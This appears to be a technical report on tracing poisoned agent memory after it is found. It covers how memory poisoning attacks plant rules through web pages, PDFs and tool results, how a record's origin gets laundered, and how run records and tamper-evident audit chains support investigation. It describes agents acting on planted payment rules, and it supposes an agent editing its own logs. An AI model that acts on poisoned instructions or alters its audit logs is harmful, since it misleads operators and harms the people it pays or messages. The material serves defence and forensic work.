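# Tracing the effects of poisoned agent memory after it is discovered

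## Agent memory, poisoned records and the questions an operator faces

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company database. The model on its own keeps nothing from one task to the next, so developers add persistent memory, a store outside the model where the agent saves facts, preferences and lessons from past work and retrieves them for new tasks. In a memory poisoning attack, someone gets the agent to save false or malicious content in that store. The agent then acts on the content, possibly many times and weeks later, without further effort from the attacker.

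Deleting a poisoned record solves only part of the problem. By the time it is discovered, the agent may have relied on it in dozens of tasks, sent messages or payments because of it, and written new records that repeat it in other words. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, has to work out what the record affected.

### How an agent's memory works

A *run* is one execution of the agent on a task, from the request to the final output. A *memory record* is one stored item that the agent can retrieve in a later run. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on how agent memory becomes poisoned, divides records by content into facts about the user or the environment, accounts of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent loads and follows step by step. Procedures affect behaviour most directly, because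 the agent executes them. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, calls stores of such records nonparametric memory, whether they consist of text, graphs or database entries, because the information sits outside the model's parameters. An operator can therefore list, copy and delete these records far more easily than anything a model learned in training.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned content through five memory systems, describes the use of the store as a loop with three steps: retrieve, interact and write. When a request comes in, the memory system searches the store and returns some records, and the surrounding software puts them next to the request in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. The model then reasons, calls tools, reads the results and answers. Afterwards, the memory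 system reviews what happened and keeps some of it, perhaps by extracting a fact, writing a summary or merging the new material into an old record.

In their notation, *M*ₜ₋₁ is the store as the previous run left it and *x*ₜ is the new request. The retrieved context is *c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), where ρ is the system's search method. After the run τₜ, the store becomes *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ), where *U* is everything the system does when it writes. Most of the difficulty comes from how these equations are linked. The run depends on the retrieved context, the context depends on the old store, and the new store depends on the run. Anything in memory can therefore affect what the agent does and, through that, what it will remember next.

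Systems differ in what triggers a write to memory. An agent may save something because it received an explicit instruction to, because its standing instructions are to keep whatever seems relevant, because a long session has filled the context and the software calls for a summary, or because it has finished a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure. Dash and colleagues point out that only an explicit instruction determines the exact words stored. In the other cases, the model decides what to keep and how to phrase it, so the record may not match any sentence the agent read.

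Memory systems also differ in how they retrieve records, which matters even more for tracing. Some search for records close in meaning to the request, some have a second model pick the relevant ones, and some place every record in the context every time. Dash and colleagues tested two agents built on the same language model. Hermes loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of each session, while OpenClaw looks into memory only when it calls a search tool. Of the malicious entries the researchers managed to store, 64.7% influenced a follow-up session on Hermes and 17.4% on OpenClaw. The difference is in the expected direction, but the figures rest on different sets of successful writes, so they are not a clean comparison of retrieval methods. They also suggest that clean-up will differ between the two designs. Nearly every session since the write is suspect on an agent like Hermes, whereas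 the operator of an agent like OpenClaw has to know which searches returned the record.

### How poisoned records get in, and why they last

A *poisoned record* is a memory record with false or malicious content that an attacker caused to be stored. The attacker doesn't need access to the store, because agents read web pages, documents and emails, and content from any of these can end up in memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds corrupted tool results, which an agent may save as part of its regular operation. Ordinary conversation can also plant a poisoned record. In one of the 310 cases in *MemSecBench*, a benchmark by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), an exchange with a smart-home assistant planted a standing rule that it should share device data with an after-sales group. One memory system stored this rule as a line in a text file, another as a database row, a third as a row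 linked to separate entries for names and topics, and a fourth as a structured note with keywords. An operator searching for a poisoned record might therefore need to look for any of these forms.

Filters catch some poisoned content that reads like a command. Dash and colleagues found that filters did worse, mostly much worse, on content that resembles a plausible policy or an honest account of a past success. Poisoning may not even involve any single offending sentence. *MemForm* (2026) considers attackers who skew what an agent learns by influencing its experiences, feedback or tool results. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of *MemPoison* (2026), Gao, Xia and colleagues found that filters admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when something later triggered them.

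A stored record has no effect until the agent retrieves it, so it can lie dormant for a long time. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users and then opened new conversations with six models. In the tests aimed at conversational behaviour, where a second model chose which memories to bring up, the false memory surfaced in 90–95% of conversations on a related topic and 3–8% of those on an unrelated one. A false payment preference can therefore sit harmlessly through a month of meeting notes and travel bookings. Age does not reliably prevent a record from being retrieved. Yang and colleagues tested five systems on sequences of up to 60 tasks. Although most systems retrieved the poison less often over time, Letta still retrieved it in more than half of the tasks that came 31 or more places after the attack.

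By then the web page or email has dropped out of the context, and the record may carry no trace of it. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a web page that tells the agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up monitoring. The model that condenses the session into memory records this as the user's own workflow, so the instruction survives but its origin is lost. The effect appeared with all six models they used to write memories. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports Louck's finding that origin can also be lost when a trusted tool echoes the untrusted text or an attacker manufactures corroboration for it. Agents without a memory feature have a similar problem. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) examines coding agents whose software summarises every long session, merging trusted and untrusted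 text.

A summary can also lose the conditions attached to a statement. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier's onboarding PDF in which an attacker has placed a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. On 30 May a user asks the agent to review the document. The agent stores the payment details as a supplier preference but leaves out the date, so the temporary arrangement now looks like a standing rule. On 13 July the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

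### What the operator has to find out

Tracing starts once somebody knows or suspects which record is bad. They may have found it through a filter, an audit or a complaint from a supplier who never got paid. Detection is a separate problem with its own literature, and it matters here only because it gives tracing a starting point. That starting point is the *root*, which is either the poisoned record itself or the source it came from, such as the PDF. The operator then needs to know which runs had the poison in their context, which outputs it changed, which other records were derived from it, and what has already left the system.

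An *exposed run* is a run whose context contained a poisoned record or something derived from one. An operator can find these runs by searching the logs if the logs hold the content that each retrieval returned, but many hold only the names of the operations. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two sessions with the same log entries: recall a fact, draft an email, send it. The recall returned the poisoned rule in one session and an unrelated, harmless fact in the other, so nobody could tell from the entries which session was exposed.

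Because of the loop described above, the search must continue past the root to any *derived records*. These are memory records written with the help of earlier records, such as a summary of a run in which the agent followed the poisoned rule. Yang and colleagues distinguished the originally poisoned entries from those that later writes had created or altered. Even with attacks that were not tuned to the memory system, between 18% and 40% of the tasks in which poison surfaced involved at least one of these created or altered entries, depending on the system. Their set-up probably understates the spread in at least one respect, because they withheld retrieved memories from the material that the system could write back, so the poison could spread only through the agent's own actions and answers. Dash and colleagues describe a worse variant in agents that revise their procedures after each use.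 As long as the malicious step causes no error, the agent treats it as proven and builds later versions around it.

To find such descendants, an operator needs *lineage*, the recorded links from each record, action or output to the items it was made from. Many papers call this provenance. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the subject, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring lineage from timing, because a record that appears shortly after another was not necessarily made from it.

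Deleting records from the memory store cannot undo payments, emails or published files. Chen and colleagues used a check worth copying for these effects: they counted an attack as complete only if a service outside the agent, such as a mail server, held evidence of the consequence. They did not accept the agent's own account of what it had done.

### Why exposure is not influence

An *influenced output* is one that would have been different, or less likely, without the poisoned content. Suppose the agent retrieved the supplier's poisoned record in three runs in July. In one, it looked up the supplier's delivery address. In another, it paid the invoice into the wrong account. In the third, it noticed that the account did not match last year's invoices and asked the user to confirm. All three runs were exposed, but only the last two produced influenced outputs. The address lookup would have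 come out the same without the poison, so the operator can leave it alone. The poison changed the payment. It also influenced the question to the user, even though the attack failed in that run, because the agent would have had nothing to ask about without the false record.

A match between the output and the poisoned memory doesn't prove that the memory caused the output, either. Pulipaka and colleagues mention a false memory that the user prefers a particular brand of drink. A shopping agent with that memory might recommend the brand because of the memory, or because the brand was the cheapest on the page.

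The experiments show a large gap between exposure and influence. In four of the five systems Yang and colleagues tested, attacks not tuned to the memory system produced the attacker's intended behaviour in roughly a quarter of the tasks in which the agent had retrieved the poison. The figure for the fifth system was about 14%. Tuned attacks raised the range to between 29% and 64%. Chen and colleagues, averaging over 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, found that agents recalled the malicious content in 76.1% of cases and adopted it in 53.7%, a much higher ratio of adoption to recall. Task design probably explains much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues built each later task to give the agent a natural opportunity to use the stored content, whereas many of the routine tasks in *MemoryDojo* may have offered none. Both sets of numbers can understate influence,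 because they count only behaviour that the attacker wanted and can miss runs in which the false record changed the answer in some other way.

Runs exposed to a poisoned record may not have been corrupted by it. An operator who treated them all as corrupted would redo a great deal of sound work, and the waste would grow with the reach of the retrieval method. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, also distinguishes selecting an item from granting it influence, and Wang and colleagues explain why logs alone cannot settle whether a record influenced a run. A log can show that the record entered the context, but whether the output depended on it has to be inferred, because that is a claim about what would have happened without the record. One way to infer it is *counterfactual replay*, which means running the past task again without the suspect records and checking whether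 the output changes. Since a language model can give different answers to the same input, a single changed output is weak evidence that the records had an influence, and a single unchanged output does not rule it out.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Formal arguments show what an operator can conclude under certain assumptions, for instance that the software logs every write, but not whether a given product meets them. In controlled experiments, the researchers plant the poison themselves, so they know the true answer, which a real operator never does. However, the tasks are mostly synthetic, and a second language model often judges the results. Tests of existing memory systems are closer to practice but become outdated quickly. Incident reports cover real deployments (Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock), but they depend on what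 the victim or the discoverer chose to publish.

This research is recent. Of the 71 works that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 24 date from 2026 and only five from before 2023. Most had passed peer review, but the 17 preprints cluster in the monitoring of running agents and the auditing of information flow, where an operator with a poisoned record would look for help. Research on poisoned memory is even newer and less settled. The main experiments appeared within a few months of one another in 2026, mostly as preprints, and other groups have had little time to repeat them. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, and Dash and colleagues used a single language model throughout. Recovery has had the least attention. Wang and colleagues rated six families of benchmarks on what they cover, and none earned the top mark for recovery.

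## What a run record must contain

An operator can trace a poisoned memory record only through runs that left enough evidence. That evidence is the *run record*, a log of one run detailed enough to show what entered the model's context and what came out. Most agent software logs something about each run, but typically only what its developers needed to fix bugs, and an investigation needs more. The operator has to decide what to log before any attack, because nobody can add a missing field to a run that has already finished.

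### Working back from the operator's questions

To find out whether a run was exposed, the operator needs the identifier of every memory record the run retrieved. The log should also hold each record's version number and content hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, because memory systems rewrite records in place. A supplier's entry might be correct in April and poisoned in June under the same identifier. Wang and colleagues note that if a store does not version its records, an investigator has to infer which text replaced which. The operator must also keep a copy of the text, because a hash can confirm that a given text is the one the agent retrieved but can't be used to recover it.

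Retrieving a record and showing it to the model are separate steps. A search may return ten records, but the software may pass only five to the model or cut a long one off halfway. An agent like Hermes, which loads its memory in advance, may never search for the record at all, so a log of searches would not show that the model saw it. It is safest to log just before the model call, once the software has assembled the context.

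For each memory write, the log must list the new record's parents, meaning the identifiers of the items that went into it. Software can log everything in the context when the model wrote the record, but it can't determine which of those items the model used. Logging the whole context produces too many parents, but an operator can remove the extras later and can't add parents that were never logged.

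The record must also include the source of each write, such as a web page, an email or the user. The software must assign this label itself rather than trust what the content claims about its origin. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment by Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) in which one planted line defeated a naive origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this.

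Some memory writes happen outside any user-requested run. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, describes software with a background task that, by default, scores recent items every 60 seconds and copies the highest-scoring ones into long-term memory. A log organised by user request would miss these copies, so such a task needs its own run records.

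For each tool call, the record must show what the agent actually did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) separately logs the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the observable effect. These can differ when a filter or a person intervenes. The operator also needs the recipient and destination, such as an account number, email address or file path, to know where to limit the damage.

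Counterfactual replay needs the most information. The operator needs the model version, the full prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. A memory snapshot from before the run lets the operator remove the suspect record and leave everything else in place. Saved tool results are also needed, since a web page may have changed since the run. Bindschaedler and colleagues add hashes of the agent's code, tool wrappers and installed skills.

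If the budget is limited, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and putting the rest of the budget into being able to replay runs, because even a log of individual tokens can't settle questions of influence.

Here is what a run record might hold for the supplier payment of 13 July from the previous section. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What the operator can't tell without it |
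|---|---|---|
| Run, time | run 8841, 13 July, 09:14 | which entries belong together, and in what order |
| Request | pay the July invoice from supplier N | what task to repeat in a replay |
| Retrieved record | M-207 | whether the run was exposed |
| Version, content hash | version 2, 9f3c… | whether the agent retrieved the poisoned wording or an earlier, harmless one |
| Reached the context | yes, in full | whether the model could have read it |
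| Model, prompt, settings | model build, prompt version 14, temperature 0 | whether a replay repeats the original conditions |
| Memory snapshot | S-0713 | what else the agent remembered at the time |
| Tool call and inputs | payment, €4,200, account ending 0193 | whether the false detail reached an action |
| Result | bank receipt 5520 | whether the money left |
| Recipient, destination | holder of account 0193 | whom to contact to get it back |
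| Final output | "Invoice paid", sent to the accounts team | who relied on the answer |
| Memory write | M-231, "N uses account 0193" | whether the poison now has a copy |
| Parents of M-231 | M-207, invoice email, bank receipt | that deleting M-207 leaves a descendant behind |
| Source and writer of M-231 | end-of-run summary by the model | whether the user ever said this |

### What a partial log hides

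A log of memory writes shows when the poison entered the store and, if it lists each record's parents, which records descend from it. But it misses every run that read the poison and wrote nothing to memory. If the agent had paid the invoice without saving a note about it, the log would not show the July payment.

Final answers are even less informative. The accounts team would read "Invoice paid" whichever account received the money. Privacy research gives a rough idea of how much an audit of final answers can miss. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) cites the AgentLeak benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues, in which auditors who looked only at final outputs missed 41.7% of privacy violations. Agents leaked far more in messages to one another than in their answers. Leaked data and poisoned memory are different problems, but both can pass through intermediate steps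 that don't appear in the final answer.

A run record needs more than the agent's own citations. Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest kind of link. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory record it never mentions. The reasoning a model writes out before it answers is also generated text, so it does not directly show how the model reached its decision. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the surrounding code write every log entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out of their logs, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

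The log's format also matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an attack in a synthetic log and searched for the one relevant safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on a dedicated field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and they compared their system with plain text logging rather than an established product. Still, an operator with months of logs to search would want retrievals, writes and approvals in separate fields.

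### Logging each transfer of information

Shah and Kathrotia turn these requirements into a general design, which they call a state-transfer audit. The *harness*, their term for all the code that runs between model calls, moves information between four places: the model's context, the session history, persistent memory and the outside environment. They propose writing a log entry whenever content moves from one place to another. They distinguish eight such transfers: observations from tools, assembly of the context, compaction, memory writes, merging of memory records, actions, rollback and delegation to another agent.

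Each entry has the same six groups of fields:

- the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the hash of the previous entry, which helps to reveal later tampering
- the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the approval in force, including how often the agent has already used it
- the identifiers and content hashes of everything that went in, with labels for trustworthiness and sensitivity
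- the same for everything that came out, with pointers to the full text
- the checks that the harness ran, their results, and any constraints from the user that still apply
- for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved environment, transcript and memory, tied to the state of the model server's cache

The input and output identifiers matter most for tracing a poisoned record. The output of one transfer is the input of another, so an investigator can follow content from a web page into memory and from there into a payment.

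Compaction is a weak point because it replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) found that summarising software kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. An operator who has only the summary can't tell whether a poisoned sentence went into it or whether the user had forbidden the payment. The design therefore logs which identifiers and constraints survived each round of compaction, and keeps a pointer to the full transcript.

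If a summary is labelled with the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, one untrusted web page marks forty harmless exchanges as untrusted. Investigators then have many more exchanges to check. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, tracking the origin of each claim, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them.

Caches can make even an accurate log misleading. A model server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. When an agent abandons a step, the harness removes the step's text from the prompt, but the server may keep these results. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), in which Zhang and Yang found that such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text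 was no longer in the request and so would not have appeared in a log of the prompt. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session's state between turns. Their design logs the cache identifier or, where a commercial provider hides it, a note that it is unknown.

Software also caches finished results. Sangaraju and Vissa describe a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to pick out a high-value segment and stores the list. A marketing agent without access to income data then retrieves the list but cannot tell from the customer numbers how the finance agent chose them. A figure computed from a poisoned record would spread in the same way. To address the problem, Sangaraju and Vissa attach the full derivation to every stored result. They capture it at the database connection, so the agent doesn't have to cooperate.

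When one agent hands work to another, Shah and Kathrotia log the task, the lineage of the inputs, the accompanying permissions and the returned result. Bindschaedler and colleagues include the requesting agent's identity and the hash of the corresponding entry in that agent's log, so an investigator can move from one log to the other. Without such a link, the second agent's run appears to begin with an innocent instruction. If the two agents belong to different companies, each company holds only part of the record.

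Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with planted faults. The full log let them identify the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone and 10.8% for a log modelled on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software. When they removed the input and output fields from their own design, the rate fell to 48.3%, which is the best evidence so far that a run record should include lineage fields. However, the planted faults came from six families that closely match what the design records, and the researchers left live workloads to future work. They also traced backwards from a fault to its cause, whereas an operator who starts with a poisoned record must also trace forwards, through runs in which nothing visibly failed.

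The absence of a log entry is weak evidence that a run was clean, because no logging design can account for actions that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder misses any action that bypasses it. Shah and Kathrotia accept that an attacker might steer the agent onto an unlogged channel.

It isn't clear how complete a log has to be. In Sangaraju and Vissa's experiments, leaks between departments stopped once the system had recorded 75–90% of the lineage, depending on the database. Shah and Kathrotia cite this figure, but it concerns access to database columns. It doesn't establish a safe threshold for tracing poison, where a single missing parent can hide a whole line of descendants. Sangaraju and Vissa's rule for failures is more useful here. If the system can't establish where a result came from, it treats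 the result as maximally sensitive. An operator could likewise treat memory records as suspect when their parents are unknown.

### What the records cost

Shah and Kathrotia assume, for illustration, that each entry takes 512 bytes. A run with a thousand transfers then produces about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily and more than 90 terabytes in six months. The estimate leaves out the full text of prompts, documents and tool results, which the entries only point to. Agents that work through screenshots need far more storage, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

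The 512 bytes come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, who also report a typical delay of about 48 microseconds per event. Both figures are totals for logging on synthetic workloads. Plain text logging of the same events already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the richer format adds only about half of each total. On five real traces from a coding agent, with only 38 events in all, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4. In the synthetic test, about one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system was preparing a signed fingerprint of the log for publication. In real use, Bindschaedler and colleagues would submit that fingerprint in the background.

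Shah and Kathrotia quote two other figures that have little to do with the overhead of keeping records. The first, Sangaraju and Vissa's 13.8 microseconds, is the worst-case time for checking, at retrieval, whether a requester may see every column behind a stored result. The second, 8.3 milliseconds, is the time that Aegis, a firewall for tool calls, takes to scan a call before it runs. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), during the scan Aegis extracts the text from the call's arguments, looks for signs of risk and decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask a person. It also logs the tool's name, its full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

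In Shah and Kathrotia's own test of 20,000 calls, entries averaged 524 bytes, close to the assumed figure. Seven of the eight transfers had median times between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds, and compaction had a median of 81.6. These times exclude checks that need a language model call, such as testing whether a summary preserved the user's constraints. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured the overhead of such checks on real failures.

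These numbers show that detailed logging is feasible, but none of the researchers gave their logs to an independent team after a real incident, so its usefulness in a real investigation is untested.

### What existing formats and tools record

Wang and colleagues include a checklist of what future memory systems should expose. It covers most of the fields in the example above and adds a few. For a retrieval, they want the search query, the ranking score and the claims or actions that used the record. For an update, they want the previous version and the reason for the change, and for a deletion, the affected outputs and the steps taken to recover. Current memory systems fall short of this checklist. All those they reviewed supported writing and retrieval at least in part, but the tools that tracked a record's influence were outside the memory system, and their results did not last beyond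 the session, even though a poisoned record causes harm across sessions.

Munirathinam's memorywire is closer to something an operator could install. It defines five operations: *remember*, *recall*, *forget*, *merge* and *expire*. A *remember* request must contain the agent's identifier, the type of memory and the content, and can also include a source, a confidence level and an expiry date. A *merge* request specifies the record to keep and the duplicates to merge into it. The software logs every write with the new record's identifier, so an operator can find the request that planted a poisoned record. It also logs every *recall*, mainly to detect anyone extracting memories in bulk.

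The main gap for tracing is that memorywire has no dedicated field for a record's parents. Developers could put them in the free-form metadata, but they don't have to, and two of the five memory systems that Munirathinam connected don't preserve all metadata. One of them, Cognee, doesn't return its record identifiers when it saves something, so deleting a single record through memorywire has no effect there. The source field is also optional, although deleting by source worked better than the six alternatives in PurgeBench, Munirathinam's recovery benchmark.

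OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI provide a shared vocabulary for logging model and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia report that these conventions cover times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but omit trust labels, the lineage of merged memories, what changed during compaction and the state of the cache. An operator who already uses OpenTelemetry can keep it and send Shah and Kathrotia's entries through the same system as additional records.

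Commercial tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse capture prompts, tool calls and the flow of execution, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. Full prompts are valuable evidence because they should contain any memory record the agent retrieved. If the tool keeps the text, the operator can search old prompts for the poisoned wording even without record identifiers, though the search would miss a derived record that paraphrases it. The logs that researchers publish often contain even less. Shah and Kathrotia report that when Kekatos and colleagues replayed existing agent runs, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

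### How long to keep the logs

Suppose a company keeps its logs for six months, and an operator discovers a poisoned record that the agent stored eight months ago. The logs no longer show where the record came from or which runs, if any, used it in the first two months. Records derived from it during that time have lost their link to it, so they now look like original memories. Damage from that period might still be active, but the operator can't trace it through the logs.

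Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the parts of a session that contributed to a memory record for as long as the record exists. A fixed retention period for all logs doesn't satisfy this rule, because memory records last for different lengths of time. For poisoned memory, the rule must also preserve a record's history after the record is deleted, since that is when the investigation starts. Memorywire's default is a good start, because *forget* hides a record from the agent but preserves it for auditors, with permanent deletion available for privacy requests.

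Keeping everything for years is expensive and creates a privacy risk. The designs of Shah and Kathrotia and of Bindschaedler and colleagues both store the small entries separately from the full text, so each can be kept for a different period. An operator could keep identifiers, hashes and parent links for years, and encrypt the prompts and documents so that they can be deleted sooner. Once the text is deleted, the operator can still list exposed runs and derived records, but can no longer read what the model saw or replay the run faithfully. Bindschaedler and colleagues make text unreadable by destroying its encryption keys. They leave open whether that satisfies European data protection law, since the remaining entries may still identify a person.

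The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to log events automatically. Article 19 requires providers, who develop the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who use the systems. Other EU or national law can change the period. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amending law had moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

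An assistant that pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, so its operator could decide what to log. Even where Article 12 applies, it requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not mention memory records or their parents. Sangaraju and Vissa present lineage as a prerequisite for meeting the Act's requirements, but a company could keep the required logs for six months and still be unable to trace an eight-month-old memory to its source.

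## Audit chains that show whether records were altered

The run record for 13 July shows that the agent retrieved M-207 and then paid €4,200 into the wrong account. Several parties might want to change that record. An attacker who has broken into the server might want to delete the retrieval entry so that the poisoned record stays in memory. An agent acting on malicious instructions might edit its own log files if it has general access to the machine. The operator, who may owe the supplier money, might prefer a log showing that somebody approved the payment. Du and Chen (2026) argue in *Audita* that logs built for debugging don't establish who wrote an entry, in what order entries were written, or whether any are missing. Emirdag (2026) adds that an operator can change any log it controls, and that no third party vouches for such a log.

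An *audit chain* is a sequence of log entries, each bound cryptographically to the one before, so that an investigator can detect later changes.

### How the chain works

A cryptographic hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single character of the input gives an unrelated output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Computing a hash requires no secret key, so anyone can do it, including an attacker.

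The chain starts from a fixed value h(0). Each entry then gets the hash

h(i) = H(entry i, h(i−1)).

Each hash is computed using the one before it, with h(3) going into h(4) and h(2) into h(3), so the last hash depends on every earlier entry. Here are four entries from the July run, with invented hashes cut to four characters. Someone has changed entry 2 to name M-112, a harmless record of the supplier's opening hours.

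| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request: pay the July invoice from supplier N | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2. Retrieved M-207 (now reads M-112) | b82c | 70de |
| 3. Paid €4,200 to account 0193 | 19e7 | c45b |
| 4. Told the accounts team "Invoice paid" | d604 | 8a13 |

An investigator recomputes the hashes from the top. The first one matches, but the second comes out as 70de where the log has b82c, so somebody changed either entry 2 or its hash. If the attacker also replaced b82c with 70de, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 hashed together with 70de gives c45b, and the log has 19e7. The attacker has to replace that hash too, and every later one. After that the chain is consistent again, and only someone who noted the original hash d604 beforehand can tell that the log was changed. Even then, the mismatch doesn't reveal the original content of entry 2, which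 the investigator needs a backup to recover.

Two programs may also write the same entry with its fields in different orders, which changes the hash and raises a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that allows only one way to write each entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard for agent logs, prescribes a fixed way of writing JSON, a common text format for data.

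*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small Python library that builds a chain very similar to the one above. The library adds one line per event to a file, and a checking program reports how many entries it read and where the first mismatch is. It mostly logs training runs, approvals, deployments and changes of prompt template, so an operator could use it to find out which model and prompt were live on 13 July. For individual requests it stores hashes and, optionally, a short preview, so it would not normally show that M-207 was in the context. Ojewale and colleagues call the overhead modest but report no measurements. They also claim that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but that claim is too strong for a chain without outside copies.

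### What a plain chain can't reveal

An event that never reached the log leaves no break in the chain. If the agent can contact the bank by a route that bypasses the recorder, all the hashes still match. Sequence numbers reveal a missing event only if they are assigned before the event is lost. If the bank numbers the company's payments and the log jumps from 5519 to 5521, the operator knows to ask about 5520. If the recorder assigns the numbers on arrival, there will be no gap for events that never reached it.

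It is safer to have something other than the agent write the log, such as a gateway that every tool call must pass through and that the agent can't edit. In Hood (2026), another proposed standard, the platform that runs the log signs the entries with a key that the agent doesn't have. Du and Chen add a receipt for each message, signed by its recipient. If someone deletes the message from the log, the receipt still shows that it was received. A bank keeps its own record of a payment, but nobody outside the system sees a memory retrieval. To get similar evidence for retrievals, an operator could run the memory store as a separate service that signs a receipt for every record it returns.

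The chain also protects false entries. If a compromised server writes that a manager approved the payment, that entry gets a valid hash like any other. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that an approval carry the approver's own signature, tied to the specific action. A signed receipt from the bank would likewise let an investigator compare the logged account number with the real one. Unless someone has stolen the key, a signature identifies who made a false statement, but it can't make the statement true. When memory is poisoned, the log entry for M-207 can be accurate even though the account number inside M-207 is wrong.

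Removing entries from the end of a log is easier than changing entries in the middle. If someone removes entries 3 and 4 from the example, the remaining two still verify, and the log no longer shows the payment. Sequence numbers don't help because there is no later entry to reveal a gap. Sharif's format closes each session with an entry that holds a combined hash of the whole session and, ideally, a count of its entries. An attacker could remove that entry too and make it look as if the session crashed, so Sharif advises storing the session hash in a separate system that only allows additions.

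Whoever controls the log can rewrite all of it. *Forward-secure keys* protect older entries against an intruder. The recorder authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. An attacker who breaks in on 20 July finds only the current key and can't derive the 13 July key from it. A trusted party keeps the first key to check the sequence. The idea goes back to work such as Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit as that paper, which is that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. The method also doesn't protect against an operator who kept a copy of the first key.

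The best protection against a dishonest operator is for an outside party to hold a copy of the latest hash. If an auditor received d604 on 13 July, the operator can't later produce a different history that ends in the same hash. An outside copy also protects against *forks*, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, each valid on its own, and shows one to the auditor and the other to the supplier.

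### Merkle trees and the price of outside copies

Sending every new hash to an outside party would be slow and expensive, so most designs collect entries in batches and send one hash per batch, computed with a *Merkle tree*. For the four entries above, the recorder hashes each entry to get a1, a2, a3 and a4. It then hashes these in pairs to get b1 = H(a1, a2) and b2 = H(a3, a4), and hashes those together to get the root, H(b1, b2), which changes if any entry changes.

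The tree also lets the operator prove to the supplier that entry 2 belongs to the batch without revealing what the other entries contain. The operator discloses entry 2, a1 and b2, and the supplier can recompute the root from these and compare it with the outside copy. The proof grows slowly with the size of the batch, and for 100 entries it needs seven hashes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues seal a batch every 100 events in their main configuration. They also link each batch to the previous one with R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1)), where M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, which makes a missing batch detectable. They then publish R(t) on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single party can easily rewrite.

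The layers were tested on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, with tampering at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the share of attacks the verifier detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle tree | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
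| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

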